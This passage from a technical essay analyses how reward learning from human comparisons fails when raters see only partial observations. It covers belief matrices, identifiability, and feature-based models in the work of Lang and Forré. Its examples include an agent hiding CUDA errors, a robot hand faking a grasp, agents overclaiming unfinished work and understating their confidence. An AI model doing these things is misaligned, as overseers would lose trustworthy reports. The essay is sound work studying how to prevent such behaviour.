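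These cases still fit the analysis if the message counts as part of the final state, as it has so far. Lang and Forré's trajectories already include actions, and their observations can depend on the whole trajectory, so their framework covers agent-written reports without adding the message to the state. The counting bound applies as before. The reports don't have to be true, because the equations use raters' beliefs. A learner who knows those beliefs can correctly interpret a rating of a false report.

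Treating the report as part of the state can increase the ambiguity, though. If the work can end in w ways and the agent can send any of n messages after each, there are wn outcomes but only n reports. If the rater cares about each combination of work and message, the ratings leave n(w − 1) dimensions of the reward undetermined, so every new message adds to the ambiguity. If the rater cares only about the work, there are only w values to find, and adding messages may help.

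The agent also influences which reports raters compare. The identification results assume that raters compare every possible report, but if the agent always writes "done", they have no other report to compare with that one. Developers could write the missing reports themselves, since Lang and Forré allow made-up observations for probing raters' opinions. Raters' beliefs may also shift as training changes the agent, as in the CUDA example.

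The problem would disappear if the agent's reports always revealed everything the rater cares about. But Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show why it is hard to guarantee honest reports through training. They imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about these three quantities, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining. An agent that honestly reports its beliefs can score perfectly in training, and so can one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Training might still happen to favour honesty, and the theorem doesn't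 cover methods that examine the inside of the model.

An agent with something to gain from its reports may also understate what it can do. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a user decides whether to delegate a task after an agent states how confident it is. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because an agent can gain by departing from it. An agent that expects to fail may report low confidence so that the user does the task and never sees the failure. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry in agents' claims about which things they can tell apart. Testing can expose an agent that falsely claims to see a difference, but an agent that falsely denies seeing one can pass every behavioural test by acting exactly like an agent that doesn't see it.

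*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. In its model, an evaluator chooses between answers from a better-informed and a worse-informed system, each rewarded for being chosen. There is an equilibrium in which the better-informed system gives only truthful answers, because the evaluator's way of choosing removes the benefit of saying what the evaluator already believes. This requires an evaluator who chooses with these incentives in mind, which is a much stronger assumption than the standard choice model makes about raters. Partial checks can also encourage truthful reports, although *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that this depends on how the auditor decides what to check.

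Evidence from real agents doesn't yet show how much of the problem comes from raters' limited view. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that in 67.9 per cent of runs, agents left at least one file they were asked to review untouched, and that reports on incomplete work were usually unreliable. It suggests that evaluators may have rewarded convincing summaries, but doesn't test this. It also considers another explanation, that training never included cases where the work done differed from the work reported.

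### When do richer reports help?

New reports help only if they change what the rater believes about the outcomes that matter. Variety alone is not enough, though the counting bound might suggest it is. An agent could phrase "done" in a thousand ways, but if the rater believed every version with probability 0.8, each would give the same equation, 0.8a + 0.2b = 6.

Suppose the report also gives the running time. The rater believes "done after forty minutes" with probability 0.8 but "done after four seconds" with probability only 0.5. If the rater's preferences for these over an admission of failure are 6 and 0, we get the same two equations as before, and again a = 10 and b = −10. Both equations now come from a single rater, so we don't have to assume that different people share the same values, but we do have to assume that the running time itself doesn't matter to the rater. If a false report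 after four seconds is worse than one after forty minutes, the extra detail adds two unknowns and only one equation.

Lang and colleagues give an example in which timing identifies the reward in a similar way. Two hidden states look identical to the rater, but the agent tends to stay in them for different lengths of time, so the length of the gap in the observations changes how likely the rater thinks each state is. The same two state rewards contribute to the return after a short gap and after a long one, so comparing the two cases is enough to determine both rewards.

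Even reports that all lead to different beliefs may not be enough. Lang and colleagues describe three outcomes that produce three possible observations with different frequencies. If the rater initially considers the outcomes equally likely, the beliefs after each observation are:

| Observation | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Y | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
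| Z | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The beliefs after Z are the average of those after X and Y, so the rating of Z adds no information. Raising the returns of outcomes 1 and 2 by one point each and lowering that of outcome 3 by two leaves every rating unchanged. There are as many observations as outcomes, but the ratings still leave one dimension of the returns undetermined.

The same can happen when raters see all of the work but miss something important in it. In an example from Lang and Forré, a rater judges four blocks of code and cares about four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The rater misses a vulnerability in one block and so believes that none of the code is vulnerable. The ratings are therefore equally consistent with a return function that rewards vulnerabilities and one that penalises them. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the rater does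 notice resolves the ambiguity, even though the rater still misjudges the earlier block. If the rater had missed that vulnerability too, the fifth block's rating would have given no information about how much vulnerabilities matter.

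## Can the raters' beliefs be learned along with the reward?

The learner could recover the values of the trusting and sceptical raters in the "done" example only because it was given how far each group trusted the message. Developers don't start with that information. Lang and colleagues suggest either deriving the belief matrix from a theory of how raters reason or learning it from data. Ratings alone aren't enough to learn it, because a change in what raters believe can affect the ratings in exactly the same way as a change in what they want, so developers have to make some further assumption.

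### Deriving beliefs from Bayes' rule

Lang and colleagues' theory treats the rater as an ideal Bayesian reasoner. This rater knows how tasks start, how actions change the state of the environment, and what each state shows. They don't know the agent's policy, so they begin with a prior, which gives a probability B(π) to each policy the agent might have. After each new observation, they update the probability of every combination of a policy and a partial trajectory:

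B(s₀…sₜ₊₁, π | o₀…oₜ₊₁) ∝ P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) · [Σₐ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a) · π(a | sₜ)] · B(s₀…sₜ, π | o₀…oₜ)

The first factor is the chance that the new state sₜ₊₁ produces what the rater has just seen. The middle factor is the chance that an agent with this policy moves from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. The last factor is how plausible the rater found this combination of policy and trajectory before the new observation. Summing over all policies gives the rater's belief about the trajectory.

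When observations are deterministic, the rater takes every trajectory that could have produced the log and rescales their prior probabilities to add up to one. In the CUDA example, suppose the rater expects an agent that has installed the drivers to attempt CUDA with errors hidden 40 per cent of the time, attempt it with open logging 40 per cent, and stop 20 per cent. CUDA installs in half of all attempts. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent either hid a failure (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) or stopped (0.2). These are equally likely, so p_H, the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure, is 0.5. If the rater had expected hiding 60 per cent of the time and stopping 10 per cent, p_H would be 0.75.

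The theory therefore replaces one unknown, the belief matrix, with another, the prior over policies. It also rules out some convenient assumptions about a rational rater, such as that p_H is the same for an empty log as for one that mentions only the drivers. CUDA always fails without the drivers. A rater who expected the same 40 and 20 per cent from an agent that skipped the drivers would therefore put the chance that an empty log hides a failure at 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

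### A rater who knows the policy

The rater would need no prior if they knew the agent's policy. Lang and colleagues prove that a perfect Bayesian with this knowledge judges the policy correctly on average, so J_obs = J. Suppose the CUDA agent installs the drivers, then half the time attempts CUDA with errors hidden and half the time stops. With r = 1, where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, a quarter of the trajectories are successes worth 11, a quarter are hidden failures worth −5, and half are stops worth 1. A rater who knows this and sees the short log gives a hidden failure a probability of 1/3 and expects a return of −1. They overestimate the return of a hidden failure by 4 and underestimate that of a stop by 2. Since stops are twice as common as hidden failures, the errors cancel, and J_obs and J are both 2.

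The proof is the same calculation in general form. J_obs averages over the trajectories the policy produces, then over the observations each one leads to, and then over the trajectories the rater considers possible given each observation. If the rater's probabilities are correct, these averages together weight each trajectory by its actual probability under the policy. The result doesn't require the observations to be deterministic or even informative. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who saw nothing could still work out the policy's expected return from their knowledge of the policy.

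Training needs more than a correct judgement of the current policy. It has to compare that policy with others the agent might adopt, and it does so using ratings from a rater whose belief fits the current one. The table shows what happens in the example if the rater's belief is perfect but training then looks for a better policy:

| Rater's belief fits an agent that | p_H | Short log | Hide errors | Log errors | Stop |
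|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides or stops, half the time each | 1/3 | −1 | 5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Always hides | 1 | −5 | 3 | 3.5 | −5 |
| True values | | | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the rater's ratings are correct on average for the agent that produced the logs, but training on them still leads to an agent that always hides its errors. That agent seems to be worth 5 but is really worth 3. If the rater learns about the change, training moves on to open logging, as described earlier, which happens to be the right answer here. But the belief in the second row also values stopping 6 points too low. If CUDA installed only 10 per cent of the time, stopping would be best, and the same belief would lead training away from it.

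Because the rater's belief changes between rounds, there is also no single return function that explains the ratings. The rater values the same short log at −1 in one round and −5 in the next, so a learner that pools the rounds will fit some average of the two. A rater who knew every candidate policy, and adjusted their belief to each before rating it, would avoid these problems. But that rater could predict what each agent does without watching it, so nobody would need to collect ratings of its logs. No rater knows the policy of a large neural network this well.

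### Different beliefs and values behind the same ratings

If theory can't supply the belief, perhaps the learner can estimate it from the ratings, together with the reward. The CUDA example shows why this fails. Suppose the learner already knows every reward except r. In the rater's values for the logs, belief and penalty appear only in the product p_H(5 + r), so the ratings can't separate them. Lang and colleagues don't work out the following comparison, but it follows from their formulas with a success probability of 0.5:

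| | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of a hidden failure, p_H | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Extra penalty for hiding, r | 1 | −1 |
| p_H(5 + r) | 3 | 3 |
| Value of the log that mentions only drivers | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the empty log | −3 | −3 |
| True value of logging errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| True value of hiding errors | 3 | 4 |

The two raters give identical ratings to every pair of logs, but the first wants the agent to log errors openly and the second wants it to suppress them. Ordinary training on either rater's ratings produces an agent that suppresses errors, which only the second rater wants. A developer could not work out which rater they had by collecting more ratings.

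Lang and colleagues assume that r is not negative, which rules out the second rater. This is reasonable for most people who install software, but it assumes something about what raters want, which the ratings were supposed to reveal. It also may not hold for every rater. In Lang and colleagues' own NumPy example, the rater dislikes long output from a successful installation, and a rater could feel the same about error messages. Even with the assumption, the ratings don't determine the size of the penalty. A suspicion of 0.1 with r = 25 fits them as well as a suspicion of 0.5 with r = 1. If the agent had to choose between hiding errors and stopping, stopping would be better by 10 points under the first pair of values, while hiding would be better by 2 under the second.

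Letting the rater be more suspicious of one silent log than the other doesn't help. The learner then has two products, p_H(5 + r) and p′_H(5 + r), but three unknowns, p_H, p′_H and r. The ratio of the products shows how much more suspicious the rater is of one log than of the other, but not how suspicious they are of either.

When returns are unrestricted, the ratings rule out even less. If the learner doesn't know what probabilities the rater assigns to the trajectories behind a report, it can accept any return function that puts the report's value between the lowest and highest returns of those trajectories, since some set of probabilities will average to that value. In the "done" example, the trusting raters valued the message at 6 because they believed it with probability 0.8 and gave a real success a return of 10 and a false report −10. A rater who swapped those two returns and believed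 the message with probability 0.2 would also value it at 6.

The earlier comparison with sceptical raters, which settled the matter there, doesn't rule out this mirror image. The sceptics gave the message even odds, so they would still be indifferent between it and an admission of failure if the values were reversed. In general, if two trajectories produce the same report, a learner can swap both their returns and the probabilities raters assign to them without changing any rating.

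A single fact about a rater's beliefs could be enough to determine r. If the developer knew that a CUDA rater was sure the short log hid a failure, p_H would be 1 and that rater's rating of the log would give r directly. But the developer would have to learn this from something other than comparisons of the logs.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The problem is older than RLHF. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, and it also has to assume something about how people turn what they want into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function together explain a person's behaviour if p(R) is the policy the person follows.

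Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows the person's policy perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help. They prove that every possible reward function explains the behaviour equally well, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and always returns the observed policy. They also use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the learner adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

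A theorem that allows such absurd planners may not seem very troubling. In other parts of machine learning, a preference for simple explanations usually deals with absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it doesn't do so here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they find three degenerate explanations that are about as short as any can be. For a rater who always picks the report "done", these are:

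- The rater wants nothing and picks "done" mechanically.
- The rater wants only to pick "done", and does so.
- The rater wants only to avoid picking "done", and always does the opposite of what they want.

Any correct explanation has to reproduce the rater's behaviour, and a few lines of code can turn a description of that behaviour into any of these three explanations. Each is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest correct explanation. By a similar argument, if a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, an opposite planner with the reward −R also explains it and is about as simple. We therefore can't determine whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it by choosing the simplest explanation.

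The argument has two weaknesses. First, program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which steps like putting a minus sign in front of a reward take little code. Second, their claim that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human irrationality would have to include the size of every such effect. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that with each other and sometimes with their own earlier judgement. The claim about R and −R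 doesn't depend on the conjecture.

The result applies only partly to the raters of the earlier sections, because the Boltzmann choice model fixes most of the planner and leaves only the belief open. Under this model, a rater who wanted nothing would choose evenly between all reports, so uneven choices rule that explanation out. The model excludes the reversed reward only by requiring β, the sharpness of the rater's response, to be positive. Reversing the signs of both β and the return leaves every choice probability unchanged. So even when a rater sees everything, comparisons determine the return only if one assumes that people tend to pick what they like.

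A preference for simplicity does little to help a learner find the raters' beliefs. Suppose the learner looks for the shortest description of a return function and a belief matrix that together reproduce the ratings. A short program can compute the observed return, G_obs, from any such pair. If returns are unrestricted and raters consider only trajectories that fit the report, G_obs reproduces the ratings under any beliefs about those trajectories, including the very simple belief that they are all equally likely. G_obs paired with that belief is therefore always close to the shortest description, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer any return function other than the one ordinary training already learns.

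### Assumptions and data that could help

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from watching behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and think that given enough data, a few of them might let us infer the rest.

One approach is to allow only a few specific kinds of error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), as Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, uses Bayesian inference to identify biases such as short-sighted planning together with the person's preferences. This greatly shrinks the space of planners, but limiting the errors isn't always enough. In the CUDA example, a single number, p_H, describes everything the learner doesn't know about the rater's belief, and the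 learner still can't use the ratings to separate it from the penalty.

Another approach is to learn the errors from data. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an anonymous draft that seems to be an early version of *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues. The draft uses a flexible model of the planner with many parameters. This model must either start close to noisy rationality, on the assumption that people are not too far from it, or be trained on examples where the reward is already known. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try.

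Supervision could also be used to learn raters' beliefs, starting with a task where the developer already knows the rater's values. Suppose a real success is worth 10 to the rater and a false report −10. If the ratings imply a value of 6 for the message "done", the developer can solve 10q − 10(1 − q) = 6 to find that the rater gives the message a probability of q = 0.8 of being true. The developer could then use this figure to infer the rater's values in a new task where they are unknown. This assumes that the rater trusts the agent equally in both tasks, which might fail if one task is much harder or if the agent has changed in between.

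A developer with full records of the agent's work could instead assume that raters are well calibrated, count how often each report hid a failure, and use these frequencies as the belief matrix. This method can also fail without any sign in the ratings. If half the short CUDA logs hide a failure but the rater thinks three quarters do, a learner that assumes calibration will mistake the second rater in the table for the first and train the agent to log errors that this rater would prefer not to see.

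But raters don't have to be right for the method to work. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can go for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole on the way. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person reveals their preference by taking the risk and heading for the reward they want more. Similarly, raters who wrongly distrust an honest agent can reveal more about how much they mind false reports than raters who rightly trust it, as long as the learner knows about the distrust.

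### How accurate does the belief model have to be?

Any of these methods will produce a somewhat wrong belief matrix. Skalse and Abate study the corresponding problem for the assumed link between reward and behaviour in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Lang and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the point that a wrong link can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann, citing Milli and colleagues, also warn that a learner with a wrong model of the human reward can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

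For errors in the belief matrix specifically, Lang and colleagues prove a reassuring result. Suppose the true matrix B leaves no ambiguity, and the learner uses a slightly different matrix, B + Δ. The size of the error Δ is at most ρ, where size means the most that Δ can stretch a return function of length 1. The learner knows exactly how the rater values each report and picks the return function G̃ that comes closest to reproducing these values under the wrong matrix. Then

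‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q(X, Y), where Q(X, Y) = XY(12XY² + 1)

‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared returns. Y is the largest factor by which the true belief matrix can stretch a return function. √X is the largest factor by which an error in the rater's values can grow when the learner infers the returns from those values. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's value. If that error is at most ε for every policy, the policy that looks best to the learner is at most 2ε worse than the best one.

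The theorem also requires ρ to be below a limit that shrinks as X grows. When there are exactly as many reports as unknown returns, Lang and colleagues give a simpler bound, 2ρ · ‖B‖ · ‖G‖ · ‖B⁻¹‖², which holds for ρ up to 1/(2‖B⁻¹‖).

One of their examples shows how large these numbers get. An agent picks one of two outcomes, with returns of −1 and 2, and the rater gets a signal that points to the right outcome two thirds of the time. Y is 1 and X is 9. Relative to ‖G‖, the general bound is 981ρ and holds for ρ up to about 0.027, while the simpler bound is 18ρ and holds for ρ up to 1/6. At these limits, the general bound allows an error 27 times as large as the returns, and the simpler one allows an error three times as large.

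Much smaller errors are needed for a useful guarantee. To be sure from the simpler bound that the learner will rank the two outcomes correctly, a developer would have to know the rater's trust in the signal to within about two percentage points. With the general bound, it would be less than a twentieth of a percentage point. But one can also calculate directly what the learner would infer in this example. The rater values the two signals at 0 and 1, and a learner who thinks that the rater trusts the signal with probability q infers a gap of 1/(2q − 1) between the outcomes:

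| Trust the learner assumes | Inferred gap (true gap: 3) |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 5 |
| 0.51 | 50 |
| 0.40 | −5 |

The learner ranks the outcomes correctly for any q above one half, so it can underestimate the rater's trust by 16 percentage points and still choose the right one. The bounds are far more cautious than this case requires because they allow for the worst possible error and have to hold for every belief matrix that leaves no ambiguity. But an inferred gap of 50 instead of 3 could do real damage in a larger task, where the agent has to weigh this gap against other considerations.

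The bounds are even weaker in large tasks, because ‖G‖ grows with the number of trajectories. In a task with a million trajectories, each with a return of 1, ‖G‖ is 1,000. A bound of 1% of ‖G‖ would allow an error of 10 in the value of a policy whose true value is 1.

The theorem gives no guarantee when some ambiguity remains, as it does in the CUDA example and in most cases where raters see only a final report. When reports are nearly redundant, it gives a guarantee only for tiny errors. If we treat the sceptics' rating of "done" as an additional report, the simpler bound covers errors of up to about three percentage points in the learner's estimate of their belief, but the error in the earlier example was 20 points.

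The theorem does show that if nothing else is wrong and no ambiguity remains, the error in the inferred returns goes to zero as the error in the belief matrix does. So a developer can hope to make progress by measuring beliefs more precisely, without getting them exactly right. The difficulty is finding out how large ρ is. If there are more reports than unknown returns, a developer may be able to tell that a belief matrix is wrong because it doesn't fit the ratings. Otherwise, a wrong matrix can fit them perfectly, and the developer would have to find out what raters believe some other way, such as by asking them.

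## Can a rougher model of rater beliefs be enough?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that on video it appeared to hold the ball, and the raters approved. Ordinary training rewards this trick as highly as a real grasp because the two look alike. Lang and Forré suggest interpreting the approval based on what the raters believed had happened. They believed that the hand had grasped the ball, so their approval is evidence that they like grasped balls rather than a hand in front of a camera.

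This interpretation doesn't need a full belief matrix. Raters don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of actions. A coding agent that takes 50 actions, each of 10 possible kinds, could produce any of 10⁵⁰ sequences, and a rater who reads its report thinks something more like "the tests probably passed". Lang and Forré therefore describe raters' beliefs and values in terms of features.

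### Features in place of trajectories

Suppose the rater cares about m features. The true feature strengths of a trajectory s are a list of m numbers, φ(s). A strength can be 0 or 1 for a property that is absent or present, or any other number for one that comes in degrees. The believed feature strengths b(o) are the strengths the rater thinks lie behind an observation o. The reward per feature, w, is a list of how much the rater values one unit of each feature. The return is then

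G(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_mφ_m(s)

and the rater values an observation at

w·b(o) = w₁b₁(o) + … + w_mb_m(o)

The observed return of a trajectory is the second sum, evaluated for the observation that the trajectory produces. Both sums use the same rewards w, because the rater wants the same things even when wrong about what happened. A learner can therefore infer w from ratings of what the rater believed happened, then apply it to what the agent did.

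The earlier model of Lang and colleagues, with its probabilities over whole trajectories, leads to the same formula. If a rater assigns probability B(s | o) to each trajectory, the return they expect is

Σ B(s | o) · w·φ(s) = w · Σ B(s | o) φ(s)

The last sum, b(o), is the average strength of each feature. So two raters with very different probabilities give the same ratings if they have the same averages and the same values, and the learner needs only m numbers per observation. The belief matrix is the special case in which every trajectory has its own feature. Rewards for single states are another special case, where each state is a feature and its strength is the discounted number of visits to it.

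However, the return has to be a weighted sum of the features. A rater who minds false reports penalizes claiming success only when the bug is still there. Separate weights for the claim and the bug can't express this, so the combination needs its own feature. Any return function can be written as a weighted sum with enough features, but each new feature adds another unknown reward that we have to infer from the ratings.

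### When ratings determine the return

In this example, the robot hand's behavior has two features, "grasps the ball" and "only blocks the view". A real grasp has strengths (1, 0), the trick has (0, 1), and a visible miss has (0, 0). The rater values a grasp at 10 and blocking the view at −2, so the trick is slightly worse than a visible miss.

First suppose the rater sees only clips that look like a perfect grasp and clips that show a clear miss. The rater believes the strengths are (1, 0) in the first kind of clip, whether or not the grasp is real, and (0, 0) in the second. The learner can infer from the ratings that a grasp is worth 10 more than a miss, but it can't infer anything about w₂. If it sets w₂ to 12, it still reproduces every rating, but it trains the hand to prefer the trick to a real grasp.

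Another clip has an odd shadow, which makes the rater think a grasp and a trick are equally likely. The believed strengths are (0.5, 0.5), and the rater values the clip at 4. The learner solves 0.5 · 10 + 0.5w₂ = 4 and gets w₂ = −2. This works even if the clip shows a real grasp.

The general condition follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a learner changes the rewards from w to w + d. The ratings stay the same if d·b(o) = 0 for every observation, and the return of each trajectory changes by d·φ(s). The ambiguity therefore consists of

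all functions d·φ(s), where d·b(o) = 0 for every observation o

A belief model is complete if all these functions are zero. Lang and Forré's Theorem 2.11 gives a test for this: the believed feature vectors must span the true feature vectors of all trajectories that can occur. In other words, one can build each φ(s) by scaling believed vectors and adding them up:

φ(s) = c₁b(o₁) + … + c_kb(o_k)

Any d that leaves the ratings unchanged then also leaves G(s) unchanged, because d·φ(s) is a sum of zeros. Weighting the rater's values by the same numbers c and adding them gives the return. For example, the trick's vector (0, 1) equals 2 · (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0), so its return is 2 · 4 − 10 = −2.

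If some φ(s) lies outside the span, let d be the part of φ(s) at right angles to all the believed vectors. Adding d to the rewards changes the return of s but none of the ratings. The spanning condition is therefore also necessary, unless something rules out the changed rewards in advance. If the developer already knew that raters don't care about blocked views as such, w₂ would be 0 and the first set of clips would be enough.

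"All trajectories that can occur" must include those a newly trained agent might produce. For example, the first robot hands that people rated may only have grasped the ball or missed it, and training then led to the trick.

As with the trusting and sceptical raters, small errors do more damage when the beliefs are nearly alike. If the shadow makes the rater only 5 per cent suspicious, the model is still complete and the rater values the clip at 9.4. But a learner that assumes 10 per cent suspicion infers w₂ = 4 and ranks the trick above an honest miss.

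### The CUDA logs again

The condition assumes that the rater's value for each observation is known, but comparisons determine these values only up to a shared constant. Adding a feature whose strength is always 1 accounts for the unknown constant. The constant matters for the agent that installs drivers and CUDA, but not for the robot hand, where the visible miss had strengths of zero and so served as a reference point.

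Suppose the rater cares only about whether the drivers and CUDA were installed and whether a failure was logged or hidden. With r = 1, the rewards are 1, 10, −5 and −6. Suppose also that the rater thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a silent log hides a failure, and that the learner knows this. The last column of the table uses rewards of 1, 12, −3 and −2 instead.

| What the log shows | Believed strengths: drivers, CUDA, logged failure, hidden failure | Value | Value under the other rewards |
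|---|---|---|---|
| Both successes | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 13 |
| Drivers, CUDA error | 1, 0, 1, 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Drivers | 1, 0, 0, 0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| CUDA error | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −5 | −3 |
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | −3 | −1 |

Every value rises by 2, so the comparisons stay the same. But with a success probability of 0.5, open logging is best under the true rewards, at 3.5 against 3 for hiding errors, while hiding is best under the other rewards, at 6 against 5.5. Even though the learner is given the rater's exact beliefs and there are only four features, it can't determine whether the rater wants errors hidden. This is because no log ever convinces the rater that the agent stopped without attempting CUDA, although the agent can do so.

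The learner could resolve the ambiguity if a log showed the agent stopping, or if the rater were more suspicious of the empty log and gave a hidden failure a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2, as in the Bayesian version of the example. With the more suspicious rater, the log that mentions only drivers would still be worth −2, but the empty log would be worth −4. Installing the drivers accounts for 1 of the 2-point gap, which the learner can calculate by comparing the two logs with CUDA errors. The remaining 1 comes from the 1/6 difference in suspicion between the logs, so a hidden failure must be worth −6.

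### Replacing the true model with one that covers it

So far the learner has needed to know which features the rater cares about and how strongly the rater believes in each, which a developer can't write down for a complicated task. A rougher correction would change only the choice model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) proposed adjusting the Bradley–Terry rule to allow for annotators' knowledge and judgement. But treating poorly informed raters as noisier wouldn't help with the robot hand, because raters who consistently mistake the trick for a grasp aren't noisy. Changing β would rescale all the inferred values, so the trick would still be valued as highly as a real grasp.

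Lang and Forré relax the requirement in a different way. Let a substitute model have its own features, with true strengths φ̂(s) and believed strengths b̂(o). There may be more or fewer of them than the rater has, and they needn't have names. The substitute covers the true model if, for all rewards w the rater might have, there are rewards ŵ with

ŵ·φ̂(s) = w·φ(s) for every trajectory, and ŵ·b̂(o) = w·b(o) for every observation

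The same ŵ has to satisfy both equations. The learner has to infer the return from the ratings, so a substitute would be useless if it could reproduce every possible return with one set of rewards but needed a different set to reproduce every possible rating.

According to Theorem 3.2, the learner recovers the correct return if the substitute covers the true model and is complete. The learner searches for any rewards v̂ that reproduce the ratings. Covering guarantees that some ŵ reproduces both the ratings and the correct return. Since v̂ and ŵ give the same ratings, completeness means that they also give the same return. So v̂ gives the correct return, and the learner doesn't need to know the rater's own features.

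Suppose the substitute for the robot hand uses the features "the hand overlaps the ball in the image" and "grasps the ball". A real grasp has strengths (1, 1), the trick has (1, 0) and a visible miss has (0, 0). With rewards of −2 for the overlap and 12 for the grasp, a real grasp is worth 10 and the trick −2, which are the correct values. The substitute covers the original if it also describes the rater's beliefs correctly using these features. It then assigns believed strengths of (1, 1) to a convincing clip and (1, 0.5) to the clip with the shadow, which gives the clip with the shadow a value of −2 + 6 = 4.

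Adding features makes covering easier, because the substitute can represent more combinations of returns and ratings, but it makes completeness harder, because the ratings must determine more rewards. Covering also can't supply information that the ratings lack. Suppose two sets of the rater's rewards give the same ratings but different returns. A covering substitute must be able to represent both, so it isn't complete either. The approach can therefore spare developers from specifying raters' beliefs exactly, but it can't resolve an ambiguity like the one in the CUDA logs.

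### A shared translation between features

Checking every possible reward would be impractical. Theorem 3.5 gives a simpler condition: there is a linear translation T, that is, a fixed table of weights, that converts the substitute's features into the rater's, with

φ(s) = Tφ̂(s) and b(o) = Tb̂(o)

In the robot hand example, the value for "only blocks the view" is the value for overlap minus the value for grasp. This holds both for what happened and for what the rater believes. After the clip with the shadow, the rater's believed values are 1 for overlap and 0.5 for grasp, which leaves 0.5 for "only blocks the view".

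Such a translation is enough for covering. If the rater's rewards are w, both equations hold when each substitute feature is given the reward it receives through the translation, ŵ = Tᵀw. If no rewards are ruled out in advance, covering also requires a translation. Suppose a rater values only one feature, at 1 per unit. The return is then the strength of that feature, so some weighted sum of a covering substitute's features must equal it, and the same weights must give the rater's believed strength. These weights form one row of T, and repeating the argument for each feature gives the other rows.

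Lang and Forré's own example of covering uses symmetry, and a symmetrical task also shows why the proviso about rewards matters. Suppose a robot can put a ball in a left or a right tray, and the rater has a separate feature for each tray but values them equally. A substitute with the single feature "ball in a tray" covers this model, because one reward can stand for two that are always equal. But no translation exists, because "ball in a tray" doesn't specify which tray. The single feature also needs less feedback. If raters only ever see balls in the left tray, their ratings determine the single feature's reward, while a learner that allowed the two trays to have different rewards would learn nothing about the right one.

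Symmetry helps here only if it holds for what the rater wants. If balls in the right tray fall on the floor and the rater cares about that, a learner with the single feature will reward the robot for dropping them.

### Building the substitute from a foundation model

Theorem 3.5 suggests where a substitute might come from. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model. For each input it computes long lists of numbers, its internal representations. Researchers often test whether a concept is present in these by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that should be high when the concept applies. A translation T is a set of such probes, one for each of the rater's features. Lang and Forré call their proposal preliminary, and it amounts to four steps:

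1. **Represent what happened.** Give a foundation model the full trajectory and take its internal representation as φ̂(s). The model has to understand the trajectory well enough for a linear probe to be able to read every feature the rater cares about. Nobody has to fit these probes or name the features.
2. **Represent what the rater believes.** Adapt the model so that, given only the observation, its internal representation mimics the rater's beliefs, and take this as b̂(o). It has to reproduce the rater's mistakes, and the probes from the first step have to give the believed strengths when applied to it.
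3. **Fit the rewards.** Find the rewards ŵ for which ŵ·b̂(o) best predicts the rater's choices. The choice model must be about right, and the observations must be varied enough for completeness.
4. **Judge the work.** Use ŵ·φ̂(s) as the return for training the agent. This must remain accurate for whatever new behaviour the training produces.

If this worked, a developer could collect ratings from people who misunderstood the work, and use them to train an agent on how those people would have rated the work had they understood it. The values would come from the ratings rather than the model, but the model would have to represent both what the agent did and what an ordinary rater would wrongly conclude.

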